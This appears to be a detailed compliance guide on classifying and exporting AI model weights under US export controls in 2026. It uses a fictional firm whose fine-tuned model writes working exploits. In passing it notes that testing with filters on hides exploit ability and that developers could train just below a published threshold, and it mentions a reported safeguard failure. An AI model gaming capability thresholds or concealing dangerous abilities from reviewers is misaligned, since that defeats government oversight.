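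| 5. Compare with the control list | A finding on each element of each relevant entry | Export control officer | The memo and a dated copy of the entries |
| 6. Check end users and uses | Screening results, the customer's written statement of use | Export control officer | Search results and correspondence |
| 7. Decide, sign and date | A memo that a stranger could follow | Export control officer and evaluation lead | The signed memo |
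| 8. Set the next trigger | New baseline scores and a latest date | Evaluation lead | The trigger sheet |

In a small company, one person may fill several of these roles, but the person who signs the classification shouldn't earn a commission on the sale.

### An invented company and its version 2

Larkfield is a fictional security company in Denver that fine-tuned an open-weight model to find flaws in software. Larkfield trained version 1 on published flaw reports and their fixes. That version could find flaws but not exploit them, and Larkfield classified its weights as EAR99. In January 2027, the company finishes version 2. Larkfield could sell hosted access to the new version, send the weights to a private software company in Brazil that won't let its code leave its own network, or publish the weights for anyone to download.

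Larkfield starts by copying the weights to storage that nobody can overwrite and recording their hash. It does the same for the filters, the system prompt and the harness that gives the model its tools. If an engineer retrains the weights halfway through the assessment, the test results apply to a model that the company no longer sells. The product name doesn't identify which version was tested, because the sales team uses it for both.

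The list of transfers includes some that aren't in the sales plan. A contractor in Warsaw has the training scripts, and an Indian engineer in the Denver office can open the weights. Keeping the model on Larkfield's own servers doesn't settle whether the engineer's access needs a licence. BIS's 2011 letter on cloud providers' foreign staff covers only customers' data, and Export Compliance Training Institute's *What Happens in the Cloud Stays in the Cloud* notes that access to other controlled software or technology may still need a licence.

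Next, the training lead compares version 2 with version 1, the last version Larkfield fully assessed. The training plan shows that Larkfield added 6,000 examples pairing a flaw with a working exploit, because its engineers had found that the model raised fewer false alarms when it had to prove each flaw. Their purpose was defensive, but they taught the model to write exploits. Larkfield keeps the plan exactly as the engineers wrote it.

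### What the tests have to show

The main test has 200 tasks that neither version saw in training. With the filters off, version 1 solves 24 of them (12 per cent) and version 2 solves 76 (38 per cent). The gain is 26 points (z ≈ 6.3), with a 95 per cent confidence interval of about 18 to 34 points. Even the lower end is well above the ten-point trigger, so testing more tasks would add little.

Larkfield also runs the original open-weight model in the same setup, and it solves nine per cent. Most of version 2's ability therefore came from Larkfield's own training, which makes it hard to argue that the company merely passed on someone else's work.

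A score of 38 per cent isn't enough to match the model to a list entry, because 4D004 concerns intrusion software rather than finding flaws. The testers therefore ask both versions to write code demonstrating each flaw they found, then sort the code by what it does. Much of it only crashes the target program. But in 29 of version 2's 76 cases, and none of version 1's 24, the code gets past the program's defences and makes it run instructions from outside, which is what intrusion software does.

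Two smaller tests cover other parts of the list. Both versions solve the same three of 40 code-breaking tasks, and neither does better than the original model on questions about chemical and biological weapons. For a model with such narrow training, these results are enough to forgo further testing in those areas until something changes, but the developer of a general-purpose model would need much more evidence.

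### Comparing the results with the list

The export control officer works through the current text of each entry, element by element. For the hacking entries, BIS's *License Exception Authorized Cybersecurity Exports (ACE) Flowchart* supplies most of the questions:

- Is the item specially designed or modified to generate, direct or deliver intrusion software?
- Is it software or technology for developing or producing such a tool?
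- Is it technology for developing intrusion software, and if so, is the export for vulnerability disclosure or cyber incident response?
- Do the encryption entries in Category 5, Part 2, or the controls on secret listening devices, also describe it?

The last question matters because License Exception ACE does not cover items those entries describe, so an exporter that stopped at 4D004 could wrongly rely on it.

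Larkfield's lawyer has a reasonable argument for EAR99, which is that the company built a tool for finding flaws and the exploits only prove that the flaws are real. But 4D004 also covers software "modified" for the listed purpose, and the training plan describes modifying the model to generate exploits. The officer decides to treat version 2 as 4D004 and records the lawyer's argument. The scripts in Warsaw probably match 4D001.a, which covers software for developing such a tool, and the unpublished training recipe probably matches 4E001.a.

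The same test score could have led to a different answer. If Larkfield had trained the model only on flaw reports and the ability to write exploits had emerged anyway, the company would have had a much better case that it had neither designed nor modified the model for that purpose. The officer therefore needs the training plan as well as the test results.

### Three ways to supply the same weights

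| Form of supply | Do the weights leave? | Likely result under the EAR | Main legal doubt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hosted access from Denver | No | No list-based licence for customers to use the model | Whether access is itself an export |
| Weights sent to the Brazilian company | Yes | 4D004, but ACE probably removes the need to apply | Whether weights are software or technology |
| Weights published for anyone | Yes | Outside the EAR once public | Which conditions on a download defeat "published" |

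With hosted access, customers upload their code and receive a report. Under BIS's cloud letters this is not an export of software, so a customer in Shenzhen can use the service without a list-based licence, even though the weights would match 4D004 if Larkfield sent them. Larkfield still checks customers against sanctions lists, because BIS noted in its 2009 letter that the Treasury may require a licence for services to certain destinations or people.

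The reports need a separate check. An unpublished explanation of how to exploit a flaw may fall under 4E001, while the demonstration code is less of a problem because the entries don't list exploits themselves. If a customer asks about its own product to repair it, the vulnerability disclosure exemption should apply, and Akin Gump's *U.S. Department of Commerce Implements New Export Controls* describes technology sent for that purpose as EAR99. The exemption is harder to claim if a user uploads somebody else's program. Larkfield therefore gives exploit demonstrations only to customers who show that they own the code or have permission to test it.

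Larkfield had also planned to let customers download a small program that would run the demonstrations on their own machines. That download would be an export, and a program that delivers exploits to a target could match 4D004 by itself. The company moves this function to its server.

The remaining doubt is whether access is itself an export, as Commerce assumed in its June 2026 letter to Anthropic. Larkfield has received no such letter and has a reasonable basis for offering the service. It would still be sensible for Larkfield to build a way to cut off foreign users within an hour, and to work out beforehand how to identify them.

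Sending the weights to the Brazilian company is an export, and 4D004 software needs a licence for Brazil unless ACE applies. ACE probably applies because the buyer is a private company. Larkfield looks up the buyer's owners, checks them against the Entity List and obtains a written statement that the company will test only its own products. Larkfield repeats the screening on the day it sends the files, because a clean result from January may be out of date by April.

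The answer would be different for a private buyer in Shenzhen. ACE, as published in the eCFR, excludes most private end users in Country Groups D:1 and D:5 (China is in D:5). It makes exceptions for a "favorable treatment cybersecurity end user", a category BIS defines, and for vulnerability disclosure and incident response. If none of these applied, Larkfield would need a licence for the sale.

The Brazilian company also has an Argentine engineer. If the law treats weights as technology, letting her inspect them in São Paulo could be a deemed reexport to Argentina. Under section 734.20, BIS doesn't count the release as a deemed reexport if the employer is authorized to have the technology and knows that an exporter could send it from the United States to the engineer's country without applying for a licence. A release to her would probably meet these conditions, but a release to a colleague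 from China might not. Larkfield therefore explains these conditions in the contract, which also forbids the customer to pass the weights on without Larkfield's consent.

**Published weights.** Publication spreads the weights most widely and leaves BIS with the least control over them. Weights that matched 4D004 before release are outside the EAR once published, whether the model solves 12 or 90 per cent of the tasks.

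However, the release has to qualify as publication. It probably wouldn't if Larkfield approved applicants one by one or if the terms forbade sharing. The effect of terms that allow sharing but prohibit illegal use is less clear. They restrict what people do with the weights rather than who may have them, so the better reading is that they don't prevent publication, but a cautious company would want advice on the exact wording.

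Copies shared before the public release can also be subject to export controls. Section 734.7 treats material that its author intends to publish as already published when it goes to certain people, including journal reviewers, researchers doing fundamental research and the organizers of open conferences. Customers who want a private preview aren't on that list, so Larkfield would have to treat a preview copy as an ordinary export of 4D004 software, even if the public release were a week away. Storing a copy privately on a foreign server before the release would need the same care, unless it met the conditions for encrypted storage.

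If version 2 had become good at breaking ciphers and matched 5D002, publishing it might not be enough to remove it from the EAR. BIS keeps published encryption software under the EAR unless it is object code whose source code is public and meets further conditions. It isn't clear what would count as the source code of a set of weights.

Publishing the weights wouldn't exempt Larkfield's private training scripts and data from export controls. Larkfield could also still need a licence under section 744.6 to help a weapons programme run the public weights.

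The export control officer can establish only that publication needs no licence. The company's leadership decides whether to give everyone a tool that writes working exploits, with no way of taking it back. In this case they decide against it, and Larkfield instead offers hosted access and sends the weights to Brazil under ACE.

### Signing the decision and keeping the records

The memo identifies version 2 by its hash, states the classification and its technical basis, lists the transfers that may go ahead, and explains why the result differs from version 1's. The evaluation lead signs for the facts and the export control officer for the legal conclusion. If they disagree, Larkfield treats the weights as listed and holds the transfer until it has resolved the question. Larkfield sets the memo out as BIS expects in a classification request, so that it can ask BIS for a ruling without starting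 again. This means the memo gives a recommended entry and its technical basis or, if Larkfield can't recommend an entry, describes the ambiguity that prevented it.

BIS's *Part 762*, in its June 2026 text, sets the record-keeping rules. These cover memoranda, notes, correspondence, contracts and the results of any classification by BIS, if they relate to a transaction under the EAR. The part also refers to documents supporting a claim that an item is not "specially designed", so the training plan belongs in the file.

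The retention period is five years from the latest of several events. Suppose Larkfield sends the weights to Brazil on 20 January 2027. In March 2029 it learns that the customer has moved a copy to an office in Chile, and the transaction ends in June 2030 when the support contract expires. The five years run to June 2035, more than eight years after the original export. If BIS or another agency asks for a record, even informally, the company can't destroy it without that agency's written permission, even after the five years have passed.

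An internal wiki, where many companies would keep this kind of file, may not meet BIS's recordkeeping rules. A company must keep original records as it made or received them, or copy them with a system that meets BIS's conditions. The system must preserve the first version and log every change, with its author and time, in a form that nobody can alter. The company also needs written procedures that identify who runs the system and how they check its quality.

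The recordkeeping requirement covers negotiations as well as completed sales. A company doesn't have to keep a simple inquiry that it turned down, unless a reasonably prudent exporter would have expected the proposed deal to lead to a violation. If a stranger asks Larkfield for the weights and suggests shipping them through a second company to hide the buyer, Larkfield must keep the message even if it refuses.

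These rules are harder to apply to hosted access and publication, because there may be no export to keep records of. Larkfield should keep the same file for them anyway. A company that publishes weights may later have to prove when they became public and on what terms, and a saved copy of the download page is evidence that is easy to keep.

### Setting the next trigger

Version 2's scores become the new baseline. Larkfield will repeat the assessment if the result on the main test reaches 48 per cent, or if the share of all 200 tasks that end in a working exploit rises from 14.5 to 24.5 per cent. Otherwise, it will repeat the assessment by 11 July 2027, six months after the officer signed the memo.

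The test is too small for the next comparison. A jump from 12 to 38 per cent was obvious with 200 tasks, but reliably detecting a ten-point gain in version 3 would take about 400 tasks. The company should write the extra tasks now and run version 2 on them before training version 3.

Larkfield trains its models to do something that a list entry describes, so any further training run of that kind requires a new assessment. If only the training data changed, the officer can reuse the reading of the entries and any customer checks that are still current, provided the officer records in the new memo which parts were reused and why they still hold.

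### Variants for a frontier developer and a university

A frontier developer will usually reach a different result at step 5. Its model may write better exploits than Larkfield's, but the release for general-purpose software can keep the model outside 4D004, so the training documents become the most important evidence. The developer also needs to test a much wider range of domains and keep its safeguard tests with its capability tests.

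The list of transfers is the hardest part for such a company. It has to cover cloud resellers, internal tools, foreign employees and every product built on the same underlying model. The developer should test that it can close each of these routes, and know which staff could repair a safeguard if foreign colleagues suddenly lost access.

A **university** with foreign researchers should first check the terms under which it received the model. If its researchers download open weights, fine-tune them and intend to publish the result without restrictions, the exclusion for fundamental research should cover their work. It does not cover controlled material that someone else supplies for the research. Suppose Larkfield lends a professor the private weights of version 2. If those weights are technology, letting a foreign doctoral student inspect them in the laboratory may be a deemed export, although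 her thesis can still be free of controls.

The sponsor's right to review the thesis can also affect the exclusion. BIS lets a sponsor review a paper solely to remove proprietary information it gave the researchers, or to protect patent rights if this causes only a temporary delay. If researchers let the sponsor block publication of their findings for its own commercial reasons, they lose the exclusion, though they can regain it when the restriction ends. The export control office therefore needs to read the research contract as well as the project description.

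The deemed-export rule goes by a person's most recent citizenship or permanent residency. A student who was born in Iran and later became a Canadian citizen therefore counts as Canadian, unless she has since become a citizen or permanent resident of another country. Asking only where she was born would give the wrong answer and might be unlawful discrimination.

### Using language models to draft classifications

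Reading the control list is slow, so it is natural to give some of the work to a language model. The Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), a think tank, tried this in *Evaluating LLM Capabilities for Commodity Classification*. The researchers gave Claude Opus 4.8, one of the stronger models of 2026, example questions and a single tool for looking up the Code of Federal Regulations. They wanted to find out whether a model could do the task at all and what patterns its answers showed.

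The results were promising. The model combined control list entries with definitions from elsewhere in the EAR, converted units correctly and used general scientific knowledge to identify an item from a description of its components. It recognised an Nvidia AI accelerator board from a picture alone. It also identified a controlled chipmaking machine from its name and model number, even though the researcher had mistyped the number.

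The researchers did not measure an accuracy rate, so a company can't use the test to estimate how often the model would be wrong. Some questions were also easier than real ones. In one case, the figures in the description matched the thresholds in a particular entry, and the model used the match as a clue. Real requests come with datasheets, letters and a lot of irrelevant detail. IAPS recommends testing several models on such material, with as many rare and ambiguous items as possible, and proposes that BIS run a pilot programme.

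A hint in the prompt could easily mislead a model about Larkfield's product. The model would probably draft a classification of EAR99 if the prompt described version 2 as a "defensive flaw finder", but it would likely identify 4D004 if the prompt included the training plan and the 29 working exploits. The quality of the draft depends on whether someone has done steps 1 to 4 properly.

*Leveraging Large Language Models for Automated Export Control Screening* (Alotaibi, Lisitsa and colleagues, 2025), an earlier test, did measure accuracy. It gave ChatGPT-4o and LLaMA-3.3 descriptions of 50 British research projects. A compliance officer at the University of Liverpool had judged whether export controls should apply to each. Across five wordings of the question, ChatGPT-4o was right about 73 per cent of the time, and giving it the UK control list made almost no difference to its accuracy. With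 the list, LLaMA-3.3 answered "maybe" 8 per cent of the time instead of 55 per cent.

Both models are now old, so the 73 per cent is weak evidence of how a current model would score. A more lasting weakness is that the setup treated one officer's judgement as the correct answer, when another officer might have disagreed on ambiguous projects.

IAPS argues that the acceptable error rate is zero and that checking a classification takes as much work as making one. On that view, a model saves labour only if it is at least as reliable as a human licensing officer. A company would need many test cases to show that. A model that makes no mistakes on 30 past cases could still have a true error rate of nearly ten per cent. Ruling out an error rate above one per cent, with 95 per cent confidence, takes about 300 cases without a mistake.

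But a model can be useful without saving labour. Larkfield's officer could classify version 2 first, then ask a model for every entry that might apply and look into any disagreement. That would take longer than working alone, but it might catch an entry the officer had forgotten, such as 4D001.a. A tool from the Pacific Northwest National Laboratory (PNNL) works similarly. According to PNNL's *Assisted Export Control Compliance*, it uses several AI agents to produce a set of possible entries and leaves the determination to an export control professional. The description gives no performance results.

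The officer should keep the prompt, the model's version and the draft with the memo. Using a hosted assistant can itself create an export problem, because the prompt may contain unpublished exploit techniques that the provider's foreign staff could read. Larkfield should use a service whose contract and access controls prevent this, or run a model on its own computers.

### Common errors

**Copying the old classification forward** is an easy mistake to make because most updates don't change the classification. BIS's *What is an ECCN?* suggests asking an item's developer for its classification, but tells exporters to review the answer because classifications can change over time. If Larkfield had reused version 1's EAR99, the sale to Brazil would probably still have been lawful, but only because ACE was available. The same mistake with a private buyer in Shenzhen could have led to an unlicensed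 export.

**Testing only with safeguards on** would have hidden nearly all of the change. With its filter running, version 2 solves 14 per cent of the tasks, because the filter blocks most requests that involve exploits. The difference from version 1's 12 per cent gives z ≈ 0.6, so an inattentive reviewer would have recorded no significant change. But the Brazilian company will hold the weights and can run them without Larkfield's filter.

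**Treating EAR99 as permission to export** is a mistake because EAR99 classifies the item, not the transaction. Version 1 is still EAR99, but Larkfield may need a licence if a reseller in Dubai wants a copy for a company on the Entity List.

**Relying on the deleted entry for weights** can lead to a wrong answer in either direction. A large developer might apply for a licence under ECCN 4E091, which no longer exists. Larkfield might notice that its model took far less than 10^26 operations to train, conclude that no control applies and never look at 4D004. Official pages can mislead people who don't check the date. The July 2026 copy of section 748.3 from BIS, which predates by four months the removal of the entry by the rule Morrison Foerster describes, still invited developers to ask for confirmation that a model fell outside 4E091. A language model that answers from memory can also be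 out of date, so whoever drafts the memo should save the current text of every entry it cites.

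## Asking the government and acting on a changed result

If a new assessment leaves real doubt about a model's status, the company can ask the government before sending anything abroad. It can use four official routes, each for a different question.

| Route | What it settles | Time limit | What asking risks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Classification request to BIS | Which ECCN describes the item, or that it is EAR99 | 14 calendar days | An unwelcome entry that the company can no longer dispute in good faith |
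| Advisory opinion from BIS | How BIS interprets the EAR, or whether a planned sale needs a licence | 30 calendar days | A broader reading than the company had assumed |
| Jurisdiction ruling from the State Department | Whether the arms regulations apply instead of the EAR | None in the EAR | Loss of the EAR's licence exceptions |
| Licence application to BIS | Whether one particular transfer may go ahead | 90 calendar days, with pauses | Refusal, or conditions on the sale |

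The company first determines whether the item is under military export jurisdiction, because BIS expects anyone requesting a classification to have already established that no other agency has exclusive control of the item. If the US Munitions List doesn't settle this, BIS advises asking the State Department's Directorate of Defense Trade Controls for a formal ruling.

A **classification request** can cover six items, and sometimes more if they are closely related. Larkfield, the fictional company in Denver, could ask about its weights, training scripts, training recipe and exploit-running program together. BIS's *§ 750.2 Processing of Classification Requests and Advisory Opinions* sets the 14-day limit and describes the reply as covering whether an item is subject to the EAR. Under section 748.3, however, nobody may cite a classification as proof of this. That rule is more specific, so a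 developer shouldn't use a reply to show, for example, that its weights count as published.

BIS also has a special procedure for confirming that software isn't "specially designed", and the Departments of Commerce, State and Defense must all agree. The procedure suits a product that differs slightly in form from an unlisted one but performs the same. A model that has just gained an ability doesn't fit that description, so its developer should use the ordinary request.

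An **advisory opinion** suits questions about hosted access better than a classification, which only interprets the control list. The request should explain how the service meets the conditions BIS has applied in the past. *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* lists these conditions as foreign users being unable to download the software and not receiving any code, licence key or controlled technology. A company can also name a customer and ask whether BIS would probably grant a licence, though a favourable reply doesn't bind BIS to issue one. However, BIS may adopt the view Commerce took in June, that access is itself an export, and the developer would then lose a reasonable argument for continuing its service.

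A **licence application** takes longest. BIS's *§ 750.4 Procedures for processing license applications* gives BIS nine days for its first check and the other departments 30 days to make a recommendation. If they disagree, a committee chair has 14 days to decide. Two higher bodies then have 11 days each, and a dissenting department has five days to appeal after each of the three decisions, the last time to the President. If the dispute goes all the way, the stages use up the whole period:

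9 + 30 + 14 + 5 + 11 + 5 + 11 + 5 = 90 days

A department that misses its 30-day deadline counts as having no objection. But the review period can pause while BIS waits for the applicant's answers, checks the buyer abroad or seeks assurances from another government, so the wait may be much longer. An application can also settle the simpler questions, because BIS checks the stated classification and returns the application if the transfer doesn't need a licence. A company can appeal a refusal to BIS's Under Secretary, but BIS must receive the appeal within 45 days of the date on the notice.

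Even 14 days is a long time for a developer that updates its model every few weeks. An answer about a training method or a form of access will stay useful longer than one about a single version. Asking reveals to the government what the model can do, which may worry a company that remembers the June letter. But not asking offers little protection if the company already has good reason to think a transfer needs a licence.

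### The covered frontier model process

A developer can't use any of these routes to find out how the government rates its model's hacking ability. President Trump created a separate process for rating this in Executive Order 14409 on 2 June 2026. Section 3 gave the Treasury, the NSA and the federal cyber defence agency CISA 60 days to build a classified benchmark and set a threshold. The NSA's director consults other officials before designating a model above that threshold as a "covered frontier model".

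The agencies also had to design a voluntary framework. A developer can use it to ask whether a model under development would qualify, give the government access for up to 30 days, and help choose "trusted partners" who will get the model early. The 30 days come before the release to those partners, and the order doesn't limit how long the partner stage lasts. A developer that schedules only a month between the start of government access and the public launch may therefore not have allowed enough time.

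The benchmark covers only cyber ability, so the order as written would not lead the NSA to designate a model that was poor at hacking but could help design a dangerous pathogen.

Section 3 also rules out reading it as authority for a mandatory "licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement" for new models. This clause limits only what section 3 authorises, and section 5 leaves the departments' existing legal powers intact. Commerce's letter to Anthropic ten days later relied on export control law, so it did not contradict the order's text.

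### What is known about the August framework

On 3 August, the White House announced that it had finished the framework on time but wouldn't publish it. Axios' *White House finalizes AI framework behind closed doors* reports that Anthropic, OpenAI and Google had commented on a draft. The order classifies the benchmark but not the framework, though an official told Axios that the White House still didn't have to "broadcast" the framework. *The Many Open Questions* (Conner, 2026) reports that it was still unpublished on 13 October.

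Most of what outsiders know comes from press reports and unnamed sources, which Nolan (2026), in *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private. Smaller AI labs aren’t happy*, brings together:

- The framework covers closed models that are state of the art and pose a national security risk. A person familiar with the briefing said officials had not clearly defined either "state of the art" or "national security risk".
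- Developers should submit a version that is as close to launch as possible.
- Officials from several parts of the administration run the review.
- The model stays in a high-security environment with detailed access logs, and the developer's own employees have limited access to it.

If the government did ask for a nearly finished version, the benefit is that it tests what users will get. But the developer may then learn of a serious problem when there is little time left to retrain the model. The limits on staff could be just as disruptive if the people who repair the safeguards lose access.

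The reported exclusion of open-weight models is odd from a security point of view. The order itself refers to "AI models" without limiting them to closed ones. Publishing a model's weights also generally takes them outside the EAR, so the one kind of release that nobody can reverse may get neither an NSA review nor an export control check. The same gap applies to the Chinese open-weight models that worry US officials.

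Developers of open models disagree about whether the exclusion helps them. They may face fewer obstacles than their closed rivals, but Nolan reports fears that customers will prefer products that seem "government-approved". Stan (2026) reports in *A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage* that open-source developers were also largely left out of the framework's preview, and that a coalition from the left and right wants the framework published.

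### Is it voluntary in practice?

The left-leaning Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* argues that the process is voluntary "in name only". It cites the June letter to Anthropic, OpenAI's limited preview of GPT-5.6 at the government's request, and a July news report that the administration had given that model the "green light" for a broad launch. It argues that these steps together amount to a licensing system, though no single one does. The right-leaning Foundation for American Innovation's *What Should Be Done* (2026) had reached much the same conclusion by 26 June.

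*New AI Executive Order Calls for Frontier Model Security, Early Government Access*, by Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, finds no penalty in the order for companies that decline to take part, but warns that they may be at a disadvantage when seeking government contracts, federal cyber resources or trusted partner status. Just Security argues that courts would quickly block a mandatory system because the order cites no statute that would support one.

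The June letter is weaker evidence of compulsion than the critics suggest. Commerce sent it after a reported failure of Fable 5's safeguards and seven weeks before the framework was finished, so it can't have been a punishment for refusing to take part. The GPT-5.6 case is better evidence, because OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, called the government's request "bad news" and said the company had planned an open launch. BIS Under Secretary Jeffrey Kessler's July warning to the House committee is better still, because it linked export controls directly to the voluntary process.

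A frontier developer can therefore refuse without breaking the order, but refusing probably makes a letter more likely. There is much less evidence of pressure on smaller companies. A business like Larkfield would have little reason to join unless it wanted the government as a customer.

### Can a secret threshold guide anyone?

In *Five Questions the US Government Should Answer*, De Mooy (2026) accepts that governments may need to review powerful models before release and keep some test details secret. But she argues that a developer should be able to predict, before training ends, whether its model will need a review. Under export controls, the government has long made this possible by publishing limits, such as encryption key lengths, while keeping its methods classified. She proposes a public screen based on computing power or capability, while the detailed tests stay secret.

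If the NSA published its tasks, developers could train a model to stay just below the threshold, and hostile governments would learn which attacks the agency fears most. Those are good reasons to hide the tasks, but less convincing reasons to hide the general categories of ability or what happens when the 30 days run out. De Mooy would let the release go ahead at that point unless officials identified a legal power to stop it, and would give developers written reasons and an appeal.

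The threshold can guide a participating company, because officials may share assessments with developers "as appropriate". Levi and colleagues advise such companies to find out early which staff will need security clearances. A company without cleared staff may be unable to discuss the result even if the NSA is willing to share it. Customers and developers outside the process get almost no guidance, so they have to rely on their own tests and public evaluations.

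Another concern is that the NSA both sets the standard and decides which models meet it. The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) recommends using federally funded research centres, such as MIT's Lincoln Laboratory, as independent assessors, and having the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) publish the criteria for trusted partners. Outside assessors could catch mistakes, but they would add some delay and wouldn't make a classified threshold easier to predict. The threshold may also become less important in deciding which models the government tests, since DiMolfetta reported in August that the NSA wants access to "all" AI models.

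### What links the designation to export controls

A covered frontier model designation is separate from an export classification. The NSA's director designates models under the order, while the exporter or BIS classifies them under the EAR, and neither the order nor the EAR makes one decision determine the other. A designated general-purpose model could be EAR99, and Larkfield's version 2 might be far below the NSA's threshold even though it probably matches 4D004.

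Completing the NSA's review does not give the developer an export licence either. If the government agrees that a British bank can be a trusted partner, and the bank wants the weights on its own servers in London, the developer still has to classify the weights and check whether that transfer needs a licence. Conner also lists as an open question whether the framework prevents developers from sharing models with foreign governments. The answer could affect a company that sends its models to British government testers.

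A designation could have practical effects under export controls. Once a developer learns of it, the developer cannot plausibly claim not to know that the model has serious cyber abilities, which could matter under end-use controls that depend on knowledge. The test results might also give Commerce grounds for another letter or support a temporary control list entry in the 0Y521 series. Such an entry needs the agreement of the Defense Department, which includes the NSA.

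Commerce already takes part in the framework through NIST's director, but the order doesn't state whether reviewers may pass a model's results to BIS. The order does require limits on how the government uses and discloses what it receives. Before handing over a model, a developer should ask whether its agreement allows the government to use the results in an export control decision.

### Choosing a response

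When an assessment shows that a planned transfer needs a licence, or leaves serious doubt about whether it does, the company should first stop that transfer. It may not have to stop everything else. The best response depends on whether the problem comes from the item, the recipient or the form of supply.

**Delay** makes sense when an answer is a few weeks away. It does little harm if the model isn't yet on sale, and unlike most of the alternatives, it doesn't rule out any other option. A delay of several months for a licence is harder to justify if only a few customers need one, since the company can usually serve the others in the meantime.

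Staged release lets a developer see how a small group uses a hosted model before opening it to everyone. OpenAI did this with GPT-5.6, and the broad release followed about two weeks later. Staging is much less useful for weights, because sending them to even one foreign customer is an export, and that customer can keep the copy whatever the developer decides later.

**Limits on functions** are a good choice when a product has one troublesome ability. Larkfield could keep offering hosted flaw-finding while turning off exploit-writing. It could also remove network tools or shorten the time the model can run. These limits work only while the developer controls the system, so they don't help with exported weights.

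**Restrictions by country** are suitable when the licence requirement depends on the destination. They are fairly easy to apply when the developer sends out model weights, because it knows who receives the file. With hosted access, users can hide their location with a virtual private network, so billing details and business records are better evidence of location than an IP address alone.

**Restrictions by nationality** are a much bigger step. The June letter covered every foreign person, including those in the United States, so no location check could have satisfied it. Most controls don't go that far. A company that starts excluding people by citizenship without a legal need could lose customers and violate anti-discrimination law.

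**Foreign employees** need separate treatment because many of them can access the model's weights as well as use the product. Opening or copying the weights may be a deemed export, but on BIS's traditional reading, sending prompts to the hosted model is not. The company can therefore remove an employee's access to the weights while it applies for a licence and let them keep using the hosted model, unless a government letter also covers that use. It should decide based on each person's current status under the EAR and the access their job requires.

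A **licence** is the right choice when the transfer is important and the recipient is identifiable, such as a named customer or employee. It works badly for millions of anonymous users. The company has to follow any conditions BIS attaches, which may include limits on use that it can't easily enforce after transferring the weights.

### What a company can take back

A developer can withdraw hosted access within minutes if it has built the controls to do so, but it can't recall the answers users have already received or a rival model trained on them. Copied weights are harder to withdraw than hosted access. A contract can require the customer to delete them, and the developer can stop supplying updates and support, but it usually can't confirm that no copy remains.

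A rule change doesn't normally turn an earlier lawful export into a violation, but the new rule can apply to later actions, such as sending an update or moving the weights to another country. Under BIS's November 2026 chip rule, for example, existing data centres that miss a 90-day licensing deadline "face future export restrictions". Morrison Foerster calls some of BIS's claims about the legal status of earlier deployments contestable. Exporters should therefore read the transitional terms of each new rule instead of assuming that old transfers are safe.

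The chip rule also has a 30-day allowance for qualifying shipments already on their way. Such an allowance helps little with model weights, which may take only minutes to send. A company planning a large transfer near a rule's effective date should check the rule again on the day of the transfer.

The position is different if the model was already more capable when it was transferred than the company realised. Suppose a developer sent weights abroad in January, and better testing in March shows that they matched a control list entry all along. The law didn't change between those dates, so the January transfer may have been a violation even though nobody knew about the ability.

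### When voluntary disclosure arises

A company faces the question of whether to disclose when it finds that it may already have broken the rules. Neither a higher test score nor a new licence requirement is a violation. BIS's *§ 764.5 Voluntary self-disclosure* treats disclosure as a reason for a lighter penalty, and a deliberate decision not to disclose a significant apparent violation as a reason for a heavier one.

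Suppose Larkfield reused version 1's EAR99 classification, sold version 2 to a private buyer in Shenzhen without the required licence, and discovered the mistake on 1 March 2027. Larkfield should notify BIS's Office of Export Enforcement as soon as possible, then review its other exports. BIS recommends that the review go back five years. If the office receives the notice on 1 March, the full account is due 180 days later, on 28 August.

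The notice earns credit only if senior management authorised it and it arrives before the government learns of substantially the same facts from another source and opens an inquiry. The office still decides how much weight to give the disclosure and can refer the case for criminal prosecution. If the buyer hasn't finished downloading the weights, Larkfield should stop the download and telephone the office at once, because BIS makes an exception to the written notice requirement when there is still time to keep an item from an unauthorised recipient.

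The same mistake with the Brazilian buyer would be much less serious, because License Exception ACE was probably available. If there was a violation at all, it would probably be minor or technical. A company can report such violations briefly and combine those from the same quarter, and the office generally resolves them within 60 days.

Once Larkfield knows that the Shenzhen export may have been unlawful, even sending a security patch for that copy could be a further violation. It can ask BIS for permission when it makes the disclosure, but permission doesn't excuse the original export. Bringing an unlawfully exported item back to the United States requires only a notice to the office. It isn't clear how that would work for weights, since the buyer can return the file and keep a copy. Larkfield should ask the buyer for a signed confirmation of deletion and include it in its account, though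 this is weak proof.

### Preparing to restrict only some users

Anthropic shut off every customer in June because it couldn't reliably separate foreign users from American ones in real time. Another company could avoid this only if it had already sorted at least some of its users into foreign and American, and even a good check makes mistakes. If ten million foreign users try to log in and the check wrongly admits one in 200, 50,000 get in. A letter that covers every foreign person doesn't allow any such errors unless Commerce agrees to the method.

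Checking everyone's passport in advance would also be intrusive, and most users would never benefit. It would be more practical to verify organizations that can't tolerate an interruption, such as hospitals and utilities. Each would confirm which of its staff are US citizens, lawful permanent residents or otherwise outside the EAR's definition of a foreign person. After a letter like the one in June, the developer could keep those staff members' accounts open and move everyone else to an older model that the letter didn't cover. The developer should ask BIS beforehand whether it would accept this check, since without an answer the developer may still decide that a full shutdown is safer.

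The developer should also have these ready:

- separate switches for each model, country, customer group and sensitive tool, including access through cloud resellers;
- a current list of employees who can open the weights, with enough US persons on each shift to keep the safeguards working;
- a draft classification request and licence application, updated after each full assessment;
- contract terms that let it suspend access, stop support and require customers to delete weights;
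- at least one cleared employee who can discuss a classified test result;
- a tested fallback model, and notices telling customers what will change.

A company needs to test the switches under realistic conditions. It might block one test account in each country, remove foreign employees' access to a copy of the system, and check that the remaining staff can still repair a filter. It should also try to reach the restricted model through every internal tool and reseller, because missing one route could force it to go back to shutting the model down completely.
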